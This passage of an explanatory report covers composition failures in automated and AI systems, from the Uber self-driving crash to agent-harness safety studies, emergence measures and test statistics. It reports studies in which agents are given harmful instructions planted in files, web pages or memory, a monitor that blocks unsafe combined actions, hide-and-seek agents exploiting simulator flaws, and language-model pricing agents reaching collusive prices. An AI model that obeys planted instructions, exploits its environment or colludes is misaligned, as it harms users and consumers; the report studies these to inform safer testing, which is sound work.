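| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
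| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

All this time, the woman was walking across the road. Her earlier positions would have shown this, but the system discarded them each time it reclassified her. It did not predict that she would be in the car's way until 1.5 seconds before the impact. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

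The braking logic now used up most of the time that was left. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard again and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert her when that second began. If the car could not then avoid the collision within these limits, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alert and gentle braking began 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

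A one-second pause does little harm if the system recognises a hazard four seconds ahead. Here the system had already lost those seconds because its classifications kept changing. Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved her. Going by the recorded speeds, if the car had braked within the software's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at a little over 30 mph, mainly because the software limited how quickly braking could build up.

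The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency brake, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. As with call forwarding and call waiting, each system had been designed to handle the situation alone. Switching off Volvo's system avoided the conflict but removed a safeguard.

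The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she had been looking down towards her phone. According to the NTSB, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been attentive. It attributes her long distraction to automation complacency. People tend to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, so a human backup of this kind is not independent of the system she or he watches.

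The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The accident was also not purely a composition failure, because one part was plainly inadequate. The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. But the wrong label might not have been fatal if the path prediction had kept her earlier positions.

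After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and removed the one-second pause. It also moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking commands take priority. When Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through the new software, the system classified the woman correctly and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and it included other changes, so the result does not show which change mattered most.

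### Updates that pass their tests separately

Some agents now revise their own harness by storing lessons in memory, rewriting their instructions, saving useful procedures and building new tools. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such updates can cause composition failures without an attacker. They generated the updates with existing methods, ran them all in one shared harness with the model Qwen3-32B, and evaluated them on three sets of safety tests.

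For each request, the agent ran in four configurations: with neither of two updates to different components, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. A pair of updates was eligible if the agent was safe in the first three configurations and could still do the task with either update alone. An eligible pair counted as a failure if the agent broke a safety rule when it had both updates.

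| Safety tests | Pairs tried | Eligible pairs | Failures | Failures left with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 (1.27%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 (0.08%) |

The researchers also tested sets of three updates in all eight configurations. In 15 of 138 eligible sets on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench, the agent was safe with each update alone and with every pair but unsafe with all three, so checking every pair would have missed these failures.

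These figures show that such failures occur, but they don't reliably measure how often. Zhang and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate that. All 600 AgentDojo pairs come from 60 versions of one banking request, and each pair combines the same new tool with one of ten other updates, so the 22 failures are far from independent. With only 11 eligible pairs, the true rate on Agent-SafetyBench could be from about 2% to 50%.

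Chance may also account for some failures. The study does not mention repeated runs of the same configuration. If an agent acted unsafely in 5% of runs regardless of its updates, about 5% of eligible pairs would fail by chance. The researchers tried to rule this out by checking each run's record for evidence that the violation depended on both updates.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. If memory, instructions and tools each have n entries, and a combination contains at most one entry of each kind, the number of combinations across components is

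3n² + n³

There are 1,300 combinations with ten entries of each kind and 1,030,000 with a hundred. With a hundred of each, one new entry adds 10,200 combinations. Retesting the whole harness after each update is easier, but it covers only the interactions that happen to occur in the tests. One such method left 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures unfixed.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that keeps a list of combinations of entries that might affect one another. When an update arrives, the monitor proposes new combinations that involve it, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which entries are active. When all the entries in a listed combination are active in the same decision, the monitor checks the resulting action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

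With the monitor, at most 1.27% of eligible pairs still failed on any of the three sets. The monitor checked 20.1% to 33.6% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action added 81 to 140 seconds per task and reduced the total number of failures from three to one.

The monitor's safety check uses each benchmark's own definition of a violation, so the experiment mainly shows that the monitor checks at the right moments. A company would still need a reliable way to recognise an unsafe action. It is also unclear how much the monitor reduces the agent's usefulness. On AgentDojo, the agent completed the task for 59.2% of eligible pairs with the monitor on, but the study has no comparable figure with it off.

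### The same model in different harnesses

*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety depends on the model alone, in which case developers could test a model once and put it in any harness. The study ran all 20 pairings of four harnesses and five models on the same 328 cases, each with a harmful instruction planted in a place such as a file, a web page or the agent's memory.

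The safest harness depended on the model, so a harness chosen because it was safest with one model could be the wrong choice for another. Among runs in which the agent either acted unsafely or demonstrably handled the planted instruction safely, OpenClaw had the lowest unsafe rate with three of the models, and Hermes had the lowest with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The model still mattered a great deal. Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest unsafe rate in all four harnesses, ranging from 58.0% to 63.9%, while the worst of the 20 model-harness pairings reached 93.7%. Since each pairing ran each case only once, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The results support testing the exact pairing a company intends to use, but they do not show that a model's safety record is worthless in a new harness.

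Testing whether the agent completed the user's task would not have revealed the danger either, because it did so in 4,344 of the 4,461 unsafe runs.

### Do agent teams multiply errors?

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth had a lead agent but also let the other agents message each other directly. All the systems had the same tools and total budget of tokens, the units in which models read and write text.

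Compared with using a single agent, using a team changed performance by between +80.8% and −70.0%, with an average of −0.3%. The largest gain was in financial analysis, where a team with a lead agent raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. Independent agents caused the largest decline, lowering the score for planning how to craft objects in Minecraft from 0.568 to 0.170. These scores measure task success, which is only indirect evidence about safety.

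In the study by Kim and colleagues, teams of independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks on average, compared with 53.7% for teams with a lead and 53.4% for single agents. Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, and teams with a lead 4.4 times. They estimated these factors from the text that the agents produced, to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause rather than the increase in failed tasks.

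The researchers also fitted a statistical model to predict a system's performance. It explained about 37% of the variation in performance across configurations held out from the fitting (R² = 0.373). A much simpler model, using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360. Error amplification was not a significant predictor once the model included the other factors. The full model picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks, and it predicted success rates much less accurately on an unfamiliar benchmark.

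### When is the whole safer than its parts?

Combining parts can also prevent failures. The median sensor reading used by the brake is more reliable than any one sensor's reading, as long as two sensors rarely err together. Engineers can make shared errors less likely by choosing sensors that fail in different conditions, but they need to test the sensors together in rain, in snow and behind narrow vehicles to find out whether such errors are rare.

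Cross-checking helps when errors are easy to recognise and somebody acts on them. In the study by Kim and colleagues, teams in which agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, in financial analysis, where the answers are structured numbers. Independent agents, which did no cross-checking, made 4.6% more errors. A lead agent can also restore some lost context. Teams with a lead overlooked earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. However, although they made fewer errors of these kinds, teams with a lead were not more successful than single agents across all the benchmarks.

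Checking also creates new ways to fail. Misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments made up 1.8% of cases in teams with a lead, and 12.4% when the other agents could also message each other directly. A check does nothing for safety if its result arrives after the action or the system doesn't use it.

Dividing the work helps when the pieces need little information from one another. In the financial tasks, separate agents could study company filings, news and operations, and a lead agent could combine what they found. Crafting an object in Minecraft, however, requires a fixed order of steps, and extra agents used their budget describing those steps to one another. Dividing permissions can help even when it slows the work. If the component that corrects the order database cannot pay, and the one that pays cannot edit approvals, neither can approve and pay an invoice alone. This protection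 is lost if one component will act on any request from the other.

Engineers can also prepare for conflicts they have not foreseen. Kästner and colleagues recommend isolating parts from one another where possible, as Android does by keeping apps out of each other's files. Where parts have to share control, a fixed rule can settle disagreements. If several parts of a self-driving car propose different speeds, the car can always choose the lowest. Such a rule works only if one choice is reliably safer. A lower speed often is, but there is no obvious safer choice when two agents disagree about what an email means.

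Redundancy also needs this kind of design. The NTSB concluded that restoring Volvo's emergency brake made Uber's tests safer, but Uber first had to stop the radars from interfering with each other and decide which system would control the brakes.

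## When is behaviour emergent, and can emergence be measured?

People often call failures like these emergent. Some mean that nobody could have predicted the failure from the system's parts, while others mean only that nobody predicted it, even though a better review would have found it.

### What "emergent" can mean

The invoice agent uses its correction tool to mark an unapproved invoice as approved, then pays it with its payment tool. Whether this failure counts as emergent depends on the definition of emergence.

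Philosophers usually distinguish strong from weak emergence. A property of a whole is strongly emergent if the parts completely determine it but cannot fully account for its effects. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) reports that critics have described this idea as "uncomfortably like magic". The improper payment is not strongly emergent, because the model's output, the two tools and one database entry explain it completely.

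Weak emergence, in a popular version by the philosopher Mark Bedau, requires less. The parts must produce the property in such a complicated way that the only way to derive it is to simulate the whole system. The possibility of the improper payment fails this test too, since anyone who reads the descriptions of the two tools can derive it in two steps. But running the language model may be the only practical way to find out whether it will combine the tools on a given invoice.

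Many engineers call a behaviour emergent when it surprises its designer. By this standard, the payment was emergent for a developer who added the correction tool without thinking about approvals, but not for a security reviewer who had seen the same flaw elsewhere.

The computer scientist John Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, also suspects that most such failures are just unexpected, but he asks whether the designers were unaware of a requirement, of something a part can do, or of an interaction between parts. Any of these could explain the improper payment. If the company's rule said only that the database must list an invoice as approved, the agent followed the rule and the company had left out a requirement. If the developer thought the correction tool could edit only prices and addresses, the developer misunderstood a part. If the developer knew what both tools could do but never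 considered using one after the other, the developer missed an interaction.

Checking the whole system against its stated requirements can reveal a misunderstood part or a missed interaction, but not a missing requirement. Requirements are easy to miss when they apply only to the system as a whole. Rushby gives the example of a self-driving car that must not collide with anything, although "collision" has no meaning for its brake or steering components.

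### Information that only the combination carries

Information theory offers a definition of emergence that does not depend on whether anyone is surprised. Suppose one program reads due dates from invoices and another schedules the payments. A separate coin toss for each program decides whether it writes the day or the month first, so 05/03 can mean 5 March or 3 May. If the programs use different conventions, the company pays on the wrong day.

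If you know only the reader's convention, or only the scheduler's, the chance of an error is still 50%. If you know both, you can tell for certain whether there will be an error. Each convention alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the error, and the two together carry 1 bit, the information in one fair coin toss. Logicians call this relation between the conventions and the error "exclusive or". Information that is available only from the parts together is called *synergy*.

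*Partial information decomposition* extends the idea to parts that also carry some information separately. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, it divides the total into four terms:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Red is redundancy, the information available from either part on its own. Un₁ and Un₂ are the information unique to each part, and Syn is the synergy. In the date example, the first three terms are 0 and the synergy is 1 bit. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes that behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task.

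By this definition, the improper payment is emergent after all. Suppose a separate fair coin toss decides whether an agent gets each of the two tools, and the agent makes improper payments exactly when it has both. Knowing whether it has one of the tools provides 0.31 bits of information about the outcome, and knowing this for both tools provides 0.81 bits. Since the two tools separately provide at most 0.62 bits, at least 0.19 bits must be synergy.

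The exact amount of synergy depends on a convention, so two careful analysts can report different amounts for the same system. Data can settle three quantities, the information from each part and from both together, but the decomposition has four unknown terms. In this example, redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits, so synergy could be anything from 0.19 to 0.50 bits. A common rule sets redundancy to the smaller of the two parts' individual contributions, which gives the highest possible figures for redundancy and synergy. Researchers have proposed many other rules, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some of the properties people want from such a rule contradict one another.

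The number of terms also grows extremely fast, from 4 for two parts to 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more parts, so in practice researchers examine pairs or triplets. This can miss synergy in larger groups, just as checking pairs of harness updates missed failures that required three updates.

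### A practical criterion for larger systems

Riedl and Rosas describe a simpler test that avoids the full decomposition:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − [I(X₁ now; V later) + … + I(Xₙ now; V later)]

V is a quantity that describes the whole system, such as a team's total spending, and "later" means a chosen number of steps ahead. The first term measures how well the present value of V predicts its future value. X₁ to Xₙ are the states of the n parts, and each term in the brackets measures how well one part alone predicts the future value of V. If Ψ is positive, the present value of V has more predictive power than the sum of the parts' separate predictive powers.

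Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with a row of random bits. At every step a new random row replaces the old one, but it tends to have the same parity, meaning whether the number of ones is even or odd. If parity stays the same 90% of the time, the current parity provides 0.53 bits of information about the next. No single bit in the row provides any information about the next parity, so Ψ is 0.53.

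A negative Ψ does not rule out emergence. Suppose ten parts are exact copies, V carries 1 bit, and each part predicts the future of V perfectly. Then Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. The formula subtracts the same information ten times, which could hide synergy elsewhere in the system. The result also depends on which parts, V and time interval the analyst chooses.

### Ten agents guess a number

In one guessing game, every member of a group proposes a whole number, and the sum must match a hidden target. The members cannot communicate and do not know the group's size. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten members of a group react the same way, they overshoot. For example, if the total is 10 too low and each member adds 5, the next total is 40 too high. The group does better when some members adjust their guesses and others keep theirs.

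Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play this game, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the instructions. The second also gave each agent a persona, including details such as an occupation and personality traits. The third gave the agents personas and told them to think about what the others might do. Riedl recorded how far each guess was from an equal share of the target, and used the group's total error as V.

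After a correction for bias, the practical criterion was significantly above zero with all three prompts. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a significance test at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the finding depends on pooling the groups. The result was least certain with the third prompt (p = 0.02), although other measures suggested that those groups were the best coordinated. The guesses of three agents jointly helped to predict the group's next error only with the third prompt, and more groups with that prompt had members with stable, distinct habits. However, success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

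Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups that had both did better (p = 0.014). This makes sense because synergy, as Riedl measured it, is the information that two agents' present guesses jointly provide about their own next guesses, regardless of the hidden target. Two agents can follow a predictable joint pattern while the group's total keeps swinging between too high and too low. Riedl's explanation is that a group needs both redundancy, which keeps the agents aligned on the goal, and synergy, which reflects complementary roles.

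That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. Synergy and success develop together during a game, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Riedl used a single task and did not try to show that a group does better than one agent. Three of the four other models tested gave similar results, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to coordinate.

### Does the failure persist without the interaction?

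A more direct test is to remove the interaction and see what happens to the effect. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes effects that persist without the interaction, change in size, or disappear.

Suppose the invoice agent makes improper payments on 5% of unapproved invoices. Its engineers then have the correction tool write to a separate copy of the database, which the payment tool does not read. If the rate is still 5%, the interaction was not the cause. If it falls to 1%, the interaction made an existing problem worse. If it falls to zero, the failure depended on the combination. The engineers can learn this without agreeing on a definition of emergence, and they may also have found a fix. The experiment that tested an agent with neither, one or both of two harness updates used the same logic.

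The comparison has to change only the interaction. Yang and colleagues warn that a new architecture often alters several things at once, such as who can communicate, what the agents remember and which tools they can use. The test can also miss a real interaction if the same failure can happen another way. For example, the agent might get a false approval into the database by email once it can no longer use the correction tool. Some properties, such as collusion, exist only between agents, so removing the relation between the agents removes the property by definition. For these properties, Yang and colleagues recommend comparisons that preserve the relation.

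### Differences between identical runs

Removing a part can also appear to change a system's results when that part cannot affect them. In *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system for identifying rare diseases, one agent ranks the possible diagnoses and several others work on the results afterwards. The researchers removed these later agents one at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. None of the removed agents could affect the ranking, but rerunning the ranking agent changed the share of patients with the right disease in first place by up to 2.4 percentage points.

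The variation between repeated runs can be much larger. *MANGO Arena* (2026) simulates a supply chain run by language models and measures how much each company amplifies swings in demand. When the researchers repeated a game with identical prompts, seeds and settings, the factory's amplification went from 6.9 to 113.4. A fire seemed to multiply the factory's amplification by about six in one round of games but made almost no difference in the other.

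Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured this noise for a system that lets agents share notes about failed attempts. On the first attempt at a task there are no notes, so a version with sharing should do as well as one without. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks, the two versions differed by 10 percentage points in the first run and not at all in the second. They also compared the sharing version with a third that shares notes in a different way. That gap was 18 points and statistically significant in the first run, then 3 points in the opposite direction in the second.

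For the first pair of versions, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −2 to +12 points over both runs. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared this range with ten gains that other researchers had reported for coordination designs, seven of which were below 12 points. Those gains came from other models, tasks and measures, so the comparison does not show that the seven were noise, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy present it only as an illustration. The noise also varied with the setting. On 30 airline tasks, the gaps between versions were about zero. Evaluators should therefore run an unchanged system repeatedly before attributing a difference to an interaction.

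### Tool use in hide-and-seek

A well-known case of unplanned behaviour in competing agents comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in an area with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders got a reward when no seeker could see them, and the seekers got the opposite reward. The only other incentive was a penalty for straying too far, so the agents got no reward for using objects.

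At first the hiders only ran away and the seekers only chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were climbing onto boxes and "surfing" on them to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

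Surfing worked because the simulator let agents push themselves even when they were not standing on the ground. In Rushby's terms, the designers were ignorant of what a part could do. The sequence of strategies is also a good candidate for weak emergence, because nobody knows a shortcut for deriving it from the reward and the laws of the simulated world. The sequence also depended on the training method. Agents trained with small batches never learned to defend against ramps, and fewer stages appeared when the surroundings varied less.

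Competition seems to have mattered. Baker and colleagues also trained agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations instead, and these agents moved boxes much less when they had the full range of observations. This comparison does not isolate the effect of competition, since it changed the reward along with the opponents. Some of the agents' discoveries were exploits. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an early version of the game had no boundaries, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever.

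Two later studies have reproduced parts of this, but neither is a full replication. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, report chasing and fort building by flying agents. But they rewarded hiders for closing doors and windows with objects, so their study cannot show that tool use arises without such a reward.

In *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), pretrained agents kept written notes from one round to the next. The hiders built a shelter by round 4, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10. Chi and colleagues point out that such agents already know about tools, so these round counts are not comparable with the millions of games played in the 2019 experiment. The agents' training data may also have included descriptions of that experiment. The study is therefore better evidence that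 agents can apply such strategies than that competition produces them.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Competing sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices high without any agreement. Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs can do this too. Two programs set prices in a simulated market, each learning by trial and error to increase its own profit. They could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to collude. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over ordinary competition.

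High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price. The other then lowered its price too, and both gradually returned to high prices. This response makes undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels discourage it.

Other economists dispute how general this is. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that such results can come from programs that stop exploring too early. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that programs that learned only from the prices they had charged kept prices high, while programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned could reach competitive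 prices.

Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer report that pricing agents based on GPT-4 did so in a simulated market without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the agents' prompts affected how high prices went.

There is also evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations that apparently began using pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. This comparison resembles an interaction-removal test and suggests that the effect depends on both stations. But the researchers had to infer adoption from changes in pricing, and they could not observe how the software worked.

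Emergent behaviour is not necessarily harmful. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, note that flexible collective problem solving is a main reason for using several agents. Whether a behaviour is acceptable depends on the specification. High petrol prices hurt drivers, but they are acceptable under a specification that only tells a pricing program to maximise the stations' profit. To detect collusion, a verifier would need a rule about how the sellers' prices respond to one another over time, because each price may look acceptable on its own.

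## What can a finite number of tests establish?

Checking a rule about prices over time requires testing whole runs, and there are far too many to try them all. An agent that makes 20 decisions in a row, with 10 options each time, has 10²⁰ possible runs. A computer testing a million runs per second would need about three million years to finish.

The number of states grows in the same way. A system of k parts, each with m possible states, can have up to mᵏ joint states. Ten parts with 100 states each give 100¹⁰ joint states, which is 10²⁰ again. Computer scientists call this *state explosion*. Model checkers can sometimes avoid it by analysing a smaller model exactly. Testers instead run a sample, and the sample size they need does not depend on how many runs are possible.

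### When no test fails

Let p be the probability that a run breaks the specification. If a tester makes n independent runs, the chance that none of them breaks it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the invoice agent handles 300 test invoices without an improper payment, the bound is 1%. An agent that pays without asking on 1% of invoices would still pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes 3,000 runs without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million.

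This derivation does not use the number of possible runs. Opinion polls work the same way, since a random sample of a thousand people is about as precise for a large country as for a small one. But sampling only puts a bound on how often runs go wrong. Among 10²⁰ possible runs, billions may break the rule, and if together they occur once in a million uses, a few hundred tests will almost certainly miss them.

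### When some tests fail

If some runs fail, the tester can use the share of failed runs as an estimate of the failure rate. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far off this estimate is likely to be:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Here p is the true rate, p̂ is the share in the sample, and ε is the margin of error. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives

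n = ln(40) / (2ε²)

For a margin of ±0.01, that is about 18,400 runs. A margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many, or 1.84 million.

Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true failure rate is, so it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. The rule of three needs only 300 runs without a failure to put the failure rate below 1%, about a sixtieth of the number Hoeffding's formula requires for a margin of one percentage point.

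In *statistical model checking*, a program checks each sampled run against a formal specification, and the tester uses the results to estimate the probability that a run meets it, with a stated confidence. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 simulated runs in which a neural controller drove a car along a straight road and through an intersection. One specification forbade the car from staying below a set low speed for more than three steps in a row, and 67.5% of the runs met it. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 runs give a margin of error of about ±4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence.

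The method suits black-box systems and safety properties, but a run without a violation shows only that the system kept the rule until the simulation stopped. If the invoice agent tends to break its rule after accumulating a month of memories, one-hour tests will not reveal it.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

Both formulas require independent runs. Suppose the 300 test invoices come from 30 suppliers, ten from each, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on the layout of the supplier's invoices. Then the 300 runs amount to only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

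The test runs also have to resemble actual use. Tests on domestic invoices give no bound for foreign ones. Fraud is a harder case, because a forger does not choose invoices at random. If one odd phrase makes the agent skip approval, a forger who discovers the phrase can use it every time, however rare it is in ordinary mail.

A representative sample of behaviour is harder to define for agents. Richard and colleagues point out that testers don't have to list every behaviour in advance, but they do have to bound the range of behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the whole. This is harder when an agent chooses its own sources and tools. An agent may also change without an update, because any memories it keeps after testing make it slightly different from the agent that passed the tests.

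A person or program also has to recognise each violation. If a checker misses half of the improper payments, 300 apparently clean runs only support a bound of 2%.

Testers should decide how many runs to make before they see the results, or use a sequential test, whose error rates account for early stopping. A tester who keeps adding runs until the results look good will be overconfident. The count also restarts after a repair. If the agent fails on the 250th invoice and its engineers rewrite the instructions, the 249 earlier successes don't count as tests of the revised agent.

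### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Self-driving cars are the best-known case for this arithmetic. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse takes

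3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. If self-driving cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95% confidence. Injuries are more common, so comparing injury rates takes less driving. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate, and detecting a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles.

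The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven a similar distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles on surface streets without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The second figure depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 4% higher than human drivers'.

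| | Kalra and Paddock | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 275 million, hypothetical | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Event | Deaths | Crashes with any reported injury | Injury crashes |
| Human comparison | US average on all roads | Surface streets in Waymo's areas | The same cities |
| Finding | No worse than human drivers if nobody dies | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

Waymo has not passed the test that Kalra and Paddock described, although its 271 million miles are close to their 275 million. Their figure is about deaths, and Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. The evidence on injuries is much stronger. At the human rate, there would have been 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance, but Waymo had about 182, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain.

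The choice of benchmark matters more here than the statistics. Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles is only 13% below Kalra and Paddock's human injury rate of 0.77, but the two rates measure different things. The human rate is the number of reported injuries per million miles, averaged over all American roads. Waymo counts vehicles involved in injury crashes, drives mostly in dense cities, and raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark suits its cars better, although the correction for unreported crashes is uncertain.

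Mileage is also evidence about past software. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions because separating them would make each comparison less precise. A new version could therefore be worse in some rare situation without much effect on the average. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, but even at five million a week, 275 million miles would take over a year, and the software would probably have changed again by then. Waymo therefore uses a separate process to decide whether each new version is ready, and uses the crash statistics as a check afterwards.

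Test results also may not hold in new conditions. Waymo's figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities they cover gets much snow. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to bypass a highway patrol car's traffic break. Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. Its record on city streets could not have revealed this weakness, and an injury count would not include a car that drives into a construction zone without hurting anyone.

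### Thirteen tests for 1,024 combinations

Random sampling is inefficient when failures depend on a few settings. Suppose the invoice agent has ten on/off settings, such as whether it keeps a memory, whether it can correct the order database and whether it accepts foreign currencies. These settings have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If a failure depends on only three of the settings, any test with the right values for those three can trigger it, whatever the other seven are.

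*Combinatorial interaction testing* takes advantage of this. There are 120 ways to choose three settings out of ten, and each triple has eight on/off patterns, so SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, counts 960 patterns to cover. Each test covers 120 of them, one for each triple. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, in LogiGear Magazine, gives an example in which 13 carefully chosen tests cover all 960. Testers call such a set a *covering array*. For an agent with ten optional harness updates, 13 configurations would include every pair and every triple of updates.

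There is good evidence that testing combinations of settings works for ordinary software. LogiGear Magazine cites four studies in which covering every combination of three settings detected roughly 90% of the bugs. *Our Research Program*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, describes thousands of failure reports in which nearly all failures involved six variables or fewer. If every fault in a program depends on at most n settings, covering all combinations of n settings is about as good as testing everything. But according to *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), this holds only if the program's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events.

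An agent's failures often depend on the order of events as well as its settings. An invoice agent may violate its rule if it corrects the database before paying, but not if it pays first, even though the settings are the same in both runs. A covering array can include orders of events only if testers define them as settings, and the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of events.

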